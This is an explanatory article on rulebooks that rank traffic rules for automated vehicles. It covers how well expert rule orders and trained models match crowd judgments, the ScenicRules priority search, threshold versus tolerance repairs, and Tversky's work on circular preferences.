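One person matches the group's verdict 84.1% of the time. This is not a ceiling on a model's accuracy, because a model that predicts the group's verdict can match it more often than nearly every member of the group.

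The real limit comes from labels that might have gone the other way with different voters. For a rough estimate, suppose that the true share of drivers on the majority's side is the midpoint of each band, and that 24 randomly chosen drivers vote on each pair. A model that always picked the trajectory most drivers prefer would match the majority vote on about 96% of the pairs. The actual labels come from the Bradley–Terry model, so the true limit will differ somewhat, but it should be well above 84.1%.

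The rulebook also made errors where people largely agreed. With its tree, it got about 13% of the clearest pairs wrong. These roughly 100 pairs, on which more than nine in ten annotators agreed, account for over a quarter of all its errors. Its 57% accuracy on the closest pairs is easier to excuse, since the forest reached only 61%.

The random forest also gained most of its lead on these clear pairs. It was ahead by about 7 points in each of the two highest bands and had no consistent advantage in the two lowest. Both methods used the same 14 scores, so missing rules cannot explain the forest's lead, which must come from how the methods combine the scores. For example, a forest can learn to ignore a small difference on an important rule, which a strict order never does.

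All the models look worse when compared with individual annotators. For each annotator who had judged at least 10 different pairs, the team checked whether the person or the model agreed more often with the labels on those pairs. About three-quarters of the annotators beat the rulebook, and 61% beat the forest.

Another advantage of the trained models is that logistic regression and the random forest output a confidence score with each answer. These scores correlated with the annotators' agreement (0.66 and 0.73, respectively), even though the training labels didn't include vote counts. A rulebook either ranks two trajectories or leaves them unranked, with no indication of how close the case is.

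### Gaps, thresholds and missing rules

Helou and colleagues published several pairs of clips to show where the rulebook and the crowd differed. The priority order is only one cause of these differences.

The rulebook could not rank the two clips in Pair A. The car comes closer to a vehicle on its right in the first clip and to one on its left in the second. The experts had seen no reason to rank one side above the other, but 11 of 14 annotators chose the first clip. They may have thought the left side more dangerous, or the violation on that side may have been larger.

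An engineer could close this gap by ranking the two rules equally and adding their scores. This would settle most of the 118 unranked pairs, since most of them involve these two rules.

In pair C, the car either changes lanes to keep its distance from a pedestrian off the road or stays in its lane and passes closer than the rule allows. The rulebook ranks the lane change higher, but all 14 annotators preferred the car that stayed in its lane. Helou and colleagues conclude that the clearance threshold may be too strict, because people found the lane change overcautious and did not think the other car passed too close.

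The vote could also mean that the ranking is wrong. If lane keeping ranked above clearance from pedestrians off the road, the rulebook would pick the car that carried on, even with the same threshold. One pair of clips is not enough to tell whether the threshold or the ranking is at fault. Testing this would take more clips, in which the car passes closer and closer to the pedestrian. If people began to prefer the lane change at some distance, the threshold would be the problem, and otherwise the ranking would be.

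Pair D shows the opposite fault. The pedestrian is on the road, and the first clip has the larger clearance violation, so the rulebook ranks the second clip higher. But the car in the second clip is traveling much faster, and 33 of 34 annotators chose the first. The required distance already grows with speed, though evidently not steeply enough. Changing the rule's rank would not correct this, because the rule wrongly gives the more alarming pass the smaller violation score.

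Pair E shows pedestrians at a crosswalk. The 14 rules require the car to yield to vehicles and to slow down for people in its path, but none gives a crossing pedestrian the right of way. Helou and colleagues concluded that the rulebook needs such a rule, and also rules about comfort. The vote on this pair was 13 to 7. If drivers in general were evenly divided, a split at least that lopsided would occur about a quarter of the time. The need for a crosswalk rule is obvious without the vote, so the clips were useful mainly because they led the team to notice that the rule was missing.

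In another pair, all 14 annotators accepted a minor breach of a high-ranking rule to avoid a major breach of a lower-ranking one, which a strict ranking of the rules forbids.

The team did not test the rulebook with these repairs, so the study does not show how much they would help. Better thresholds alone may not help much. When Chang and colleagues tuned the parameters of their own rules on the same data, accuracy rose only from 80.9% to 81.8%.

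### Does a guarantee make up for lower accuracy?

In pair B, the car hits another vehicle in the first clip and a pedestrian in the second. Of 34 annotators, 29 preferred the first clip. The rulebook also ranks the first clip higher, because only the second breaks the top rule. Logistic regression and the random forest both ranked the second clip higher.

Helou and colleagues base their main argument for the rulebook on this pair. Their order always ranks a trajectory with a collision below one without. A model whose parameters come only from data does not guarantee this. Safety is the most important requirement for an automated vehicle, so in their view the rulebook, though less accurate, arguably outperforms even the random forest in this respect.

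They do not explain why the two models went wrong, but a weighted sum could fail by letting a high score on a less serious violation outweigh a low score on a worse one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that logistic regression gives a penalty of 3 per unit for collisions with people and 2 per unit for collisions with vehicles. If the pedestrian collision scores 0.4 and the vehicle collision 0.9, the penalties are 1.2 and 1.8, so the model prefers the pedestrian collision. The data do little to prevent this, because pedestrian collisions are rare in the clips and hard to separate from clearance violations.

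Developers had wanted an explicit order for other reasons too. Collin, Bilka and colleagues (2021), in *Safety of the Intended Driving Behavior Using Rulebooks*, point out that if a fully machine-learned car had a collision, nobody could trace its behavior back to a specific definition. With a rulebook, developers can check the specification before any car uses it, and the preference for safety over comfort stays the same across scenarios. The rulebook also gives a one-sentence explanation for pair B, which no random forest can do.

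The guarantee also still holds when the decision tree fills the gaps in the order. The experts ranked both collision rules against every other rule, so the order decides between any two trajectories whose collision scores differ, and the tree decides only when they tie on collisions.

However, the guarantee is narrower than "safety first" suggests. It covers collisions but not near misses. Clearance from pedestrians ranks below staying in the drivable area, so a car that passes very close to someone on the road without touching them is ranked better than a car that puts one wheel on an empty sidewalk. Severity matters only between violations of the same rule, so a light bump to a pedestrian is ranked worse than a crash that kills everyone in another vehicle. Most people would presumably want the order to hold in pair B but not in this last case.

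The evidence against the trained models is also thin. Helou and colleagues present a single example, whereas a direct test would count how often each model picked the worse collision in the roughly 235 pairs that contain one. Some of the models' errors may also have arisen because collisions were sometimes hard to see in the clips. This is a reason to repair the data, but it also strengthens the case for a safeguard that does not depend on them.

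### Whether weights can give the same guarantee

The argument contrasts a ranking with weights fitted to data. But weights need not come from data, and with the right weights a sum can reproduce a ranking. Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, give a formula for them. Each of N rules, numbered from the most important, has a margin ρᵢ that is positive if the trajectory keeps the rule and negative if it breaks it. The reward for a trajectory is

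R = Σᵢ [a^(N−i+1) · step(ρᵢ) + ρᵢ/N],

where step(ρᵢ) is 1 if the trajectory keeps rule i and 0 if it doesn't, and a is a number greater than 2. The weights grow exponentially with priority, so keeping one rule is worth more than keeping all the rules below it.

With three rules and a = 2.01, the value used in the paper's experiments, the weights are about 8.12, 4.04 and 2.01. A trajectory that obeys only the top rule scores 8.12, and one that obeys only the lower two scores 6.05. The margins can change either score by at most 0.67, because the method keeps each margin between −a/2 and a/2, so the first trajectory always scores higher. With 14 rules, the top weight would be almost 9,000 times the bottom one.

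This guarantee mainly concerns which rules a trajectory keeps, not how badly it breaks the others. If two trajectories break the same rules, the average margin over all the rules decides between them, so a trajectory with a harder collision can rank higher if it has larger margins on other rules. For planning, Veer and colleagues also replace the sudden step with a smooth curve, so the match with the ranking is approximate.

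Reproducing the full lexicographic comparison, including the size of each violation, is harder. *Lexicographic Descent* (Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues, 2024) explains that a weighted sum with finite weights generally allows trade-offs between priority levels. Suppose the top rule has a weight of 1,000 and the bottom rule a weight of 1. If one trajectory does worse by 0.0005 on the top rule and better by 1 on the bottom rule, the sum favors it, even though the lexicographic order favors the other trajectory. Raising the top weight to 10,000 corrects that case, but the same error occurs when the difference on the top rule is 0.00005. The paper proves that the sum recovers the order only in the limit, as the ratios between the weights approach infinity.

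For a fixed collection of clips, though, some finite set of weights can always reproduce a fully ranked order, because each rule has a smallest nonzero difference between clips. Logistic regression could therefore have matched such an order on every pair in the dataset, including pair B. It did not because it was fitted to explain the votes as well as possible, with a penalty on large weights, and nothing in that procedure required it to put collisions first.

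A hybrid model could add that requirement by first comparing two trajectories on the two collision rules, in the experts' order, and using a random forest only if they tie. It would give the same guarantee about collisions as the full rulebook and could still use the data for everything else. Helou and colleagues suggest combining a hierarchy with something more flexible, and Chang and colleagues later kept their safety-critical rules fixed at the top while tuning the order of the rest.

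The safety argument therefore justifies fixing the top two rules by hand, but it gives no reason to prefer the experts' ranking of the other 12 to a ranking fitted to the data or to a model that does not rank them.

A complete ranking also has the advantage that it never produces cycles, such as preferring trajectory A to B, B to C, and C to A. A random forest that compares trajectories two at a time can produce them, and so could the small tree that fills the rulebook's gaps. Logistic regression without a constant term cannot, because it amounts to giving each trajectory a total score and comparing the totals.

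Ranking by hand also becomes impractical as the list of rules grows. For n rules, Helou and colleagues count up to 3^(n(n−1)/2) possible rulebooks, because in each pair either rule can rank higher or the two can stay unranked. For 14 rules the upper bound is about 10⁴³, though many of those combinations would contradict themselves. The team expected traffic law to rule out some of these and thought data would have to narrow down the rest. They left the search for the best-fitting order to future work.

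## ScenicRules: fitting priorities to the crowd's choices

In February 2026, Chang and colleagues from the University of California, Berkeley, and Iowa State University took up that search because they needed to rank the 19 rules in ScenicRules, their benchmark for testing driving software in simulated traffic. One of them, Tichakorn Wongpiromsarn, had co-written the original rulebook paper and the Reasonable Crowd study.

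The benchmark grades driving software by giving each rule an error weight that depends on its place in the ranking. A run's error value is the sum of the weights of the rules the car broke, scaled so that 1 means it broke all of them. Chang and colleagues tested two driving programs, one that tracks a given path and one trained by reinforcement learning, in 227 scenarios with 30 variations of each. In ordinary traffic without pedestrians, the average error values were 0.127 and 0.134. This gap is so small that a different order of rules could reverse which program looks better. The order therefore needs a justification, and the team's is that it agrees with the crowd's choices.

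### Too many orders to try

The 14 rules form 91 pairs, which gives an upper bound of about 10⁴³ orders, but many of the combinations counted in it contradict themselves. Three rules, for instance, have 27 combinations, of which 8 contradict themselves. Two of these rank the rules in a circle, and the other six rank one rule above a second and the second above a third but leave the first and third unranked.

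The 19 rules in ScenicRules have more than 10³⁵ possible orders, even after excluding the contradictory ones. Testing them all at a billion per second would take over 200 million times the age of the universe.

Even with more computing power, the crowd's verdicts on 1,682 pairs would not be enough to identify one order among so many. If two rules never conflict in the clips, for example, the data don't show which should rank higher. Chang and colleagues add that most of the possible orders would be hard to interpret or justify.

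### Moving rules in groups

ScenicRules sorts the rules into groups of similar purpose and ranks each group as a block, so every rule in a higher group outranks every rule in a lower one. The order within a group follows a fixed principle. For example, all its rules may rank equally, or those that protect vulnerable road users may come first.

| Group | Purpose of its rules | Starting rank |
|---|---|---|
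| Safety-critical | Prevent direct harm to road users | 1 |
| Road compliance | Keep the car where the road layout allows it | 2 |
| Safety-enhancing | Make traffic safer and smoother, even where a breach is no immediate danger | 3 |
| Social interpretability | Make the car predictable to others | 4 |
| Precautionary measures | Reduce risks that could develop later | 5 |
| Progress | Get the car to its destination | Not in the crowd test |
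| Passenger comfort | Give a smooth ride | Not in the crowd test |

The safety-critical group contains the collision rules. The road compliance group covers leaving the drivable area and driving on the wrong side of the road. Clearance from pedestrians is in the safety-enhancing group, and lane keeping is in the social interpretability group. The comfort group's three rules limit forward acceleration, sideways acceleration and jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes).

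Without progress and comfort, 15 rules remain in five groups, which can be strictly ordered in only 120 ways, or 24 if the safety-critical group stays on top. Chang and colleagues argue that including the two missing groups would not have lowered the accuracy, because both rank last. That is true of the starting order, where they could only break ties. But leaving them out means that the search never tests whether viewers sometimes put progress ahead of a rule such as staying on the correct side of the road.

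Grouping limits the orders the search can find, because it cannot split a group. If viewers would rank one safety-enhancing rule above lane keeping and another below it, no arrangement of the groups fits their choices. A user can still split the group by hand, since the order is a plain text file, according to the *Rulebooks* page of ScenicRules' documentation. The file lists the rules, the sets of rules that share a level, and the pairs in which one rule outranks the other.

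### The swap search

The search starts with the designers' order and measures how often it agrees with the crowd labels. It then tries swapping each pair of groups, one swap at a time, and measures the agreement after each. If the best swap improves the agreement, the search keeps it and begins another round. It stops when no swap helps. Computer scientists call this method greedy because it always takes the largest immediate gain and never accepts a temporary loss.

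A more cautious variant swaps only adjacent groups in the order. Chang and colleagues recommend it when the experts' order is largely reliable, because it preserves more of the original structure.

A small invented example shows how the two versions can differ. It has three groups, which start in the order safety-enhancing (E), social interpretability (I) and precautionary measures (P), and each contains one rule. Viewers judge six pairs of clips. The table compares the clip they chose in each pair with the one they rejected.

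| Pair | On E, the chosen clip is | On I | On P | An order matches the viewers if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | better | worse | tied | E is above I |
| 2 | tied | worse | better | P is above I |
| 3 | worse | tied | better | P is above E |
| 4 | worse | better | tied | I is above E |
| 5 | tied | better | worse | I is above P |
| 6 | worse | tied | better | P is above E |

The starting order, E–I–P, matches pairs 1 and 5, so it scores 2 out of 6. Swapping E and I or I and P also scores 2. Swapping E and P gives P–I–E, which matches pairs 2, 3, 4 and 6 and scores 4. The search moves to this order and tries all three swaps again. Two of them also score 4 and the third returns to the starting order, so no swap improves the score and the search ends with P–I–E.

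The cautious variant never reaches this order because it can swap only E with I or I with P. Neither swap raises the score, so it keeps the order it started with.

Three of the six possible orders score 4: P–I–E, I–P–E and P–E–I. They share only the ranking of P above E. The search returns P–I–E only because it is one swap from the starting order. The six pairs are evenly split on whether I ranks above E, so the result doesn't show that viewers rank I above E.

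### Tuning the thresholds

Chang and colleagues tune the thresholds in the rules, such as the minimum clearance, in a separate procedure that doesn't change the rules' order. Working down from the top rule, the procedure tries a list of candidate values for each threshold and keeps the one that agrees best with the crowd's choices. It tunes higher rules first because a stricter threshold near the top creates more violations there and leaves fewer pairs for the lower rules to decide.

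With ten rules and five candidate values for each, tuning one rule at a time takes 50 trials, whereas testing every combination would take almost ten million. However, the procedure never goes back to a threshold after changing the ones below it. It also picks the best value on the list without comparing it with the current one, so unless the list includes the current value, tuning can lower the agreement even on the pairs used for tuning.

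The team tested the tuned thresholds with the same five-part split and ten repetitions as the 2021 study, so accuracy was measured on scenarios not used for tuning.

### What the fitting achieved

| Version of the rulebook | Accuracy | Tested on pairs not used for fitting? |
|---|---|---|
| Starting order | 80.9% ± 1.8 | Yes; nothing was fitted |
| Starting order with tuned thresholds | 81.8% ± 2.0 | Yes |
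| Separate order for each scenario, adjacent swaps only | 85.08% | None reported |
| Separate order for each scenario, any swaps | 85.97% | None reported |
| Separate order for each scenario, every order tried | 85.97% | None reported |

The ScenicRules documentation defines accuracy as the percentage of pairs with a human verdict for which the rulebook predicts that verdict correctly. It separately counts the pairs that the rulebook cannot rank, including those in which neither trajectory breaks a rule. Taken literally, the definition treats these pairs as misses, so it is stricter than accuracy calculated only on the pairs that the rulebook can rank.

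The starting order did about as well as the trained models from 2021, although Chang and colleagues designed it without fitting anything to the data. But the 2021 study had already published several pairs that its own rulebook got wrong, and the two teams shared a member, so Chang and colleagues could have avoided some of the same mistakes.

Tuning every threshold in the rulebook gained only 0.9 percentage points, or about 15 of 1,682 pairs, which is smaller than either version's margin of error. Both versions were tested on the same scenarios, so the difference could be more reliable than it appears from those margins, but the paper gives no margin for the difference itself.

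The swap search found orders as good as the best of all 24 and needed no more than two rounds. Its speed hardly matters here, since each round takes six trials and there are only 24 orders to try. It would matter more for the dozen groups that Censi and colleagues had in mind for a full traffic code, where a round would take 66 trials and there would be 479 million possible orders. The adjacent-swap variant matched about 15 fewer pairs than the full search, so it must have stopped too early in at least a few scenarios, as in the invented case.

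### Whether the gain shows that priorities depend on context

Accuracy rose most when each scenario had its own order of priorities. The team kept the safety-critical group at the top and searched separately for the order of the other four groups in each of the 92 scenarios. Chang and colleagues conclude that the higher accuracy validates the view that people's preferences depend on context.

The idea is plausible. ScenicRules gives the examples of an ambulance on duty, which may need to drive against traffic, and a car with weak brakes, which must keep a greater distance from others. At a busy intersection, a hesitant car confuses other drivers, so predictability may deserve a higher rank. But the accuracy figures are weak evidence for the idea.

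On the whole dataset, the starting order matches 80.97% of the judged pairs. Raising this to 85.97% means matching about 84 more pairs, less than one per scenario. A scenario has about 18 judged pairs on average, and the search could choose from 24 orders to match them. The search changes the order only when agreement rises, so its score on those pairs could never fall below the starting order's, even if the viewers had picked clips at random.

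Grouping was meant to reduce the number of possibilities, but choosing an order separately for each of 92 scenarios raises it again, to 24⁹², or about 10¹²⁷, combinations. The search stays fast because the computer can handle each scenario on its own, but a model this flexible can fit a great deal of noise.

The six invented pairs show how this happens. Suppose pairs 1 to 3 come from one scenario and pairs 4 to 6 from another. P–E–I matches all of the first three and I–P–E all of the last three, so separate orders score 6 out of 6, whereas the best single order scores 4. The scores would be the same whether the viewers applied different priorities in the two scenarios or applied P–I–E in both, with close votes on pairs 1 and 5 that happened to go against that order.

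A rough calculation shows how much chance could contribute. Suppose each scenario has two separate conflicts between groups, each conflict decides four pairs, and the labels on these pairs favor the starting order 60% of the time, regardless of the scenario. Reversing the order wherever at least three of the four labels go against it would gain an average of 0.41 pairs per conflict, or 0.82 per scenario. The actual gain was 0.91. Other assumptions would give other results, but a gain of this size could arise without any effect of context.

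Part of the gain could also come from correcting mistakes in the designers' order that affect every scenario. Chang and colleagues compare the scenario-specific orders with the designers' order, but not with the best single order for all scenarios. If one swap applied to every scenario gained three points, only the other two points could come from context.

Testing the order on pairs that were not used to choose it would help to separate these explanations. According to the documentation, ScenicRules fits both thresholds and priorities on a training split, but the paper mentions a split only for the thresholds. The paper compares the search with the highest accuracy that any order achieves, which is necessarily measured on the pairs used to pick that order.

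For this test, the team would have to divide the pairs within each scenario instead of splitting by scenario, because a scenario left out of the fitting would have no order of its own. In a scenario with six trajectories, they could set one aside, choose an order from the 10 pairs among the other five, and predict the 5 pairs that include the sixth. If accuracy on those pairs dropped to that of the best single order, the scenario-specific orders would have added only a fit to noise. If it stayed clearly higher, something about the scenarios would have to explain the difference.

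Even a good result there would not be enough for real driving, where exactly the same scenario never recurs, so an engineer has to know what kind of situation each scenario's order suits. A more useful test would sort the scenarios into types beforehand, such as busy intersections or pedestrians close to the road, fit one order to each type, and check it on new scenarios of that type. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that learning preferences accurately from data is still difficult and leave it to future work.

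### Pedestrians who approach the car

In one scenario the paper describes, several pedestrians come close to the ego vehicle, and the fitted order differs from the starting order. The starting order ranks safety-enhancing rules above social interpretability, so it favors a car that keeps its distance by taking evasive action, such as changing lanes. Most annotators preferred the car to hold its course, so the search ranked social interpretability above the safety-enhancing rules for this scenario.

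Annotators made a similar choice in the 2021 study, where all 14 rejected a lane change that gave more room to a pedestrian off the road. Chang and colleagues think responsibility explains the new case, because the pedestrians, not the car, closed the gap. They suggest that rules should distinguish violations that the ego vehicle causes from those that others cause, as the 2019 rulebook paper did for collisions.

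If they are right, the scenario is poor evidence that priorities depend on context. Suppose the clearance rule counted only the distance that the car itself gave up. The car that holds its course would not break that rule, and the starting order could rank it higher for staying in its lane. Viewers would have had the same priorities as elsewhere, and the error would be in a clearance rule that counted the pedestrians' movements against the car.

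Changing the order is also the riskier fix. The new order puts lane keeping above clearance from pedestrians, whether the car or the pedestrian closes the gap. If a pedestrian stood still at the edge of the lane and the next lane was empty, a car with this order would squeeze past without moving over. A rule about responsibility would still require the car to leave more room.

The annotators could also watch the whole encounter before judging whether the evasive maneuver had been necessary, whereas a driver has to decide before knowing what the pedestrians will do. A preference for holding course is therefore weaker evidence about what the car should do when it has to decide.

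### How the wording of a rule changes the result

The approaching pedestrians raise a wider problem for fitting, since changing how a rule measures violations can have the same effect as changing its rank. According to the ScenicRules documentation, each rule gives a score at every time step of a simulation. The software then combines these scores into one violation score, usually by taking the highest or adding them up.

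Using the highest score or the total can change which car is judged worse. Suppose the required clearance is 2 m. One car passes another vehicle 1 m away for one time step, and a second car stays 1.5 m away for five steps. The first car is worse by the highest score, with a shortfall of 1 m against 0.5 m, but the second is worse by the total, with 2.5 against 1.

Other changes make no difference. The paper squares the amount by which a car exceeds the speed limit, while an example in the documentation does not. A greater excess always has a greater square, so both versions rank any two trajectories the same way. Squaring would matter in a weighted sum, but not in a rulebook that ranks the speed limit separately.

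How a rule measures violations can also determine whether the groups ranked below it ever affect a comparison. The lane-centering rule adds up the car's distance from the middle of its lane over the whole clip. Two different trajectories will almost never have exactly the same total, so a group ranked below this rule will hardly ever decide a pair. The crowd data therefore provide little evidence about where such a group belongs, at least until someone adds a tolerance for small differences.

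Chang and colleagues tested three alternative wordings on the whole dataset without changing the order of the groups. They counted the pairs on which the rulebook's preference changed and the pairs on which a different rule decided the outcome.

| Wording | Accuracy | Changed preferences | Changed deciding rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.97% | – | – |
| Clearance: add up the shortfalls instead of taking the largest | 80.92% | 6 | 1 |
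| Clearance: sort vehicles into front, left and right by the direction the car is pointing, not by its future path | 81.63% | 23 | 251 |
| Correct side: require only the center of the car to be on the correct side, not the whole car | 78.95% | 69 | 171 |

Adding up the shortfalls made almost no difference, despite the contrast in the 2 m example. The crowd data evidently contain few pairs in which a brief close pass is compared with a longer but milder one.

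The change to the correct-side rule lowered accuracy by two points, or about 34 pairs, more than twice what the team gained by tuning the thresholds. The new wording lets a car put nearly half its width into oncoming traffic without breaking the rule. Because the rule is in the second-highest group, many decisions fall to lower rules when it no longer counts these violations. The drop in accuracy suggests that viewers mind when a car is partly on the wrong side.

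The vehicles can also be sorted by the car's heading instead of its future path. On a left-hand bend, a vehicle farther along the same lane is in front of the car according to the car's future path, but may be on the left according to its heading. Sorting by heading changed only 23 preferences and slightly raised the accuracy, but it changed the deciding rule on 251 pairs, or 15% of the dataset. On most of those pairs, the rulebook still picked the same clip.

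## Letting small or unlikely violations give way

A strict order works badly when a slight breach of a high-ranking rule competes with a serious breach of a lower one. Pair F in Helou and colleagues' paper is an example (the paper's discussion mistakenly calls it pair C). In the first clip, the car passes far too close to a vehicle on its right. In the second, it strays slightly onto the wrong side of the road. All 14 annotators chose the second clip. The experts' rulebook ranked the first clip higher because it places driving on the correct side above clearance on the right.

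Swapping the two rules would get pair F right, but the car would then drive any distance into the oncoming lane to gain a few centimeters of clearance. Helou and colleagues suggest a milder repair, in which the rulebook ignores a violation of the higher rule if it is below a threshold learned from data. Another repair ignores small differences between two trajectories. Both give the same answer for pair F, but ignoring differences can produce circular rankings, in which A ranks above B, B above C, and C above A.

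### Small violations and small differences

To ignore small violations, an engineer replaces the violation score r(x) with

r′(x) = max(r(x) − γ, 0),

where γ is the threshold. Suppose the two cars in pair F have wrong-side scores of 0 and 0.05 and the threshold is 0.1. Both scores become zero, so the decision passes to clearance and the slight stray wins. Each trajectory still has a single score on each rule, whatever the planner compares it with. The new score is therefore a rule like any other, and the proof that a rulebook never ranks trajectories in a circle still holds.

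To ignore small differences, the engineer keeps the original scores and sets a tolerance. The higher rule then decides only if the two scores differ by more than the tolerance. Three invented trajectories show the trouble with this, using 0.1 as both the tolerance and the threshold:

| Trajectory | Wrong-side score | Clearance score | Wrong-side score after subtracting the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
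| A | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| B | 0.06 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 0.12 | 1 | 0.02 |

With the tolerance, B beats A because their wrong-side scores differ by only 0.06 and B has the better clearance score. C beats B for the same reason. But the wrong-side scores of A and C differ by 0.12, so the wrong-side rule decides and A beats C, which completes a circle. With the threshold, the order is B, A, C, and there is no circle.

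A planner that compares trajectories one at a time and keeps the winner would choose whichever of the three it examined last. If it starts with A and B, it keeps B, then replaces it with C. If it starts with B and C, it keeps C, then replaces it with A. A car that replans several times a second could also creep across the road, since each small step toward the wrong side is within the tolerance and gains some clearance.

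The planner could instead compare all three at once, keep those within 0.1 of the lowest wrong-side score, and pick the one with the best clearance score. It would then choose B. But if A became unavailable, it would switch to C, even though it had not chosen A.

A threshold has a different weakness. A small difference in score can still decide the comparison when at least one car is above the threshold. A car with a wrong-side score of 0.11 still ranks below one with 0.09, however much clearance it gains. If the scores are 0.50 and 0.55, the difference of 0.05 is as decisive as it was without the threshold. A tolerance would treat that pair like pair F.

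Pair F can't show which repair fits people's judgments better, because when one car keeps the rule, the difference between the two scores is just the other car's score. Researchers would need clips in which both cars clearly break the rule, one slightly more than the other. If viewers still preferred the car that left more room, the threshold would not be enough to match their judgments.

If the threshold is too large, the car can drive well into the oncoming lane without breaking the rule. Researchers could use people's choices to set the threshold, as Chang and colleagues did for the parameters of their own rules.

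Labels on single clips can serve the same purpose. *DriveJudge* (2026), which grades driving clips with vision-language models, tried many combinations of thresholds for seven driving metrics and kept the one that best matched people's labels, with an accuracy of 93.8%. However, it used the thresholds to switch off a metric when that metric gave a low score to a clip that people had called reasonable. Because the labels helped decide which metrics counted, the accuracy doesn't show how well the thresholds would work on clips without labels.

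A controller in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) has 25 rules, each with its own threshold, and a single strictness multiplier of 1.25 that tightens many of the thresholds at once. For example, the multiplier raises the minimum distance from a pedestrian or cyclist from 0.5 m to about 0.63 m. A few thousand judgments could be enough to estimate one multiplier more easily than 25 thresholds. The resulting thresholds would be accurate only if viewers were stricter or more lenient than the engineers by the same factor on every rule.

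### Tversky's circular choices

Psychologists knew about the problem with tolerances long before the first rulebooks. *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (Luce, 1956) gives a theory of preference for people who cannot notice small differences. Such a person may be indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, yet prefer A to C. Amos Tversky combined this idea with a ranking of attributes and called the result a lexicographic semiorder.

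*Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) gives the example of an employer who cares far more about intelligence than experience but knows that test scores are unreliable. If two applicants are within three IQ points of each other, the employer treats them as equally bright and hires the more experienced one. With three applicants, this seemingly sensible rule can produce the same circle as the three trajectories.

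Tversky then looked for such circles in real choices. He showed eight Harvard students pairs of gambles drawn from a set of five. The chance of winning rose by 1/24 and the prize fell by 25 cents from each gamble to the next. Students tended to take the larger prize when two gambles were neighbors in the series and the better chance when they were far apart. Six of the eight made circular choices, and the result was statistically significant for five of them. In a second experiment, 15 students chose between college applicants, and 31% of the sets of three contained a circle. Tversky would have expected 20% from consistent preferences and random error. None of the students had noticed the circles in their choices, and one of them, after hearing how the rule worked, called it "a reasonable way to make choices."

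Tversky had selected these students because they showed signs of the pattern in an earlier session, so they were not typical. He wanted to know whether circular preferences could occur reliably, and did not try to measure how common they are. Later researchers doubted even that they occur reliably. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, reexamined his data and other studies and argued that there was still no unambiguous evidence of circular preferences. Birnbaum (2010) reported four new studies in which most people combined the attributes and very few made the circular choices that one version of the semiorder predicts.

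Birnbaum's result suggests another explanation for pair F. The annotators may have weighed the two violations and found the close pass much worse, without treating the stray as negligible. Researchers could test this by keeping the stray the same and gradually reducing the clearance it gained. Annotators who ignored the stray should accept it for even a small gain, while those who weighed it against the close pass should reverse their preference once the gain became too small.

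Making the tolerance gradual would not remove the risk of circles. Tversky proved this for a broad class of methods that prefer x to y when

Σᵢ φᵢ(uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y)) > 0.

Here uᵢ(x) is the value of option x on attribute i, and φᵢ is a continuous, increasing function that turns a difference into an advantage or disadvantage. With three or more attributes, such a method avoids circular preferences only if every φᵢ is a straight line. The method is then a weighted sum that gives each option a single total. A tolerance is an extreme case of a curved φᵢ because it ignores differences below a certain size. The threshold avoids the problem because it changes each trajectory's own score before trajectories are compared.

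### Inferring tolerances from inconsistent votes

A tolerance can still be useful for describing how people choose. Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022) built a statistical method on this idea in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*. The method uses the number of votes for each option in a pair, so it can use disagreement that a single crowd label would hide.

Their model assigns each option several rewards in order of importance. For driving, the reward on a rule could be the violation score with a minus sign. Let dᵢ be the amount by which trajectory x does better than y on rule i. The probability that a viewer considers x significantly better on that rule is

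Pᵢ(x better) = 1 / (1 + e^(−αᵢ(dᵢ − εᵢ))),

and the probability that the viewer considers y significantly better is

Pᵢ(y better) = 1 / (1 + e^(−αᵢ(−dᵢ − εᵢ))).

The remaining probability, Pᵢ(tie), is the chance that the viewer sees no significant difference. The tolerance εᵢ is the size of difference that viewers treat as significant half the time. The noise parameter αᵢ controls how consistent viewers are. The result for the rule is random when αᵢ is zero and almost certain when αᵢ is very high.

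A viewer moves to the next rule only after a tie, so the overall probability of choosing x is

P(x preferred) = P₁(x better) + P₁(tie) · P₂(x better) + P₁(tie) · P₂(tie) · P₃(x better) + …

For pair F, suppose the close pass scores 0 on the wrong-side rule and 0.8 on clearance, the slight stray scores 0.05 and 0, and the noise parameter is 50. With a tolerance of 0.1 on both rules, a viewer applying the wrong-side rule chooses the close pass with probability of about 0.08 and sees a tie with probability of about 0.92. After a tie, clearance almost certainly favors the stray, so the stray's overall probability of being chosen is about 0.92. With a tolerance of zero, ties never occur, so the wrong-side rule decides alone and the viewer chooses the close pass with probability of about 0.92.

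Hüyük and colleagues fit the model by finding the parameters that make the observed votes most probable. If 14 people vote independently, the chance that all of them choose the stray is about 0.33 with a wrong-side tolerance of 0.1 and about 2 in 10¹⁶ with a tolerance of zero. One pair doesn't determine the tolerance, because a value of 0.2 would raise the chance to 0.99 and larger values would raise it further. Only pairs in which viewers reject a bigger stray can set an upper limit.

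The model with zero tolerance also differs from a strict rulebook. If two trajectories tie exactly on the top rule, a rulebook moves to the next rule, but the model never does and gives each trajectory a probability of one half. The model reproduces a strict order only if the tolerance approaches zero while the noise parameter grows fast enough for their product to grow without limit.

The original applications were medical. In a simulation of cancer treatment, the doctors' first priority was to keep the white blood cell count high enough, and their second was to shrink the tumor. The method predicted 92.4% of new preferences, compared with 89.1% for a method that infers a single reward. The method had an advantage because the simulated preferences came from the model it assumes.

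The second application used real decisions about liver transplants in the United States in 2019, with 4,070 patients and about 2.45 million comparisons between patients for an available organ. The fitted model put medical need first. When two patients' expected survival without a transplant differed by more than about 65 days, almost no difference in benefit could outweigh the difference in need. When the gap was below about 60 days, benefit and need traded off at a nearly constant rate.

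Nobody appears to have applied the method to driving data, although the Reasonable Crowd's vote counts are in a suitable form. Doing so would require two changes. First, researchers would have to fit the noise parameter for each rule, because violation scores already have a scale. Hüyük and colleagues can fix the noise at 1 because they learn the rewards, and rescaling a reward has the same effect as changing the noise. The second change is needed because the model leaves some probability for seeing no difference on any rule. The driving annotators had to choose a clip, so researchers would have to split that probability between the two clips, for example equally.

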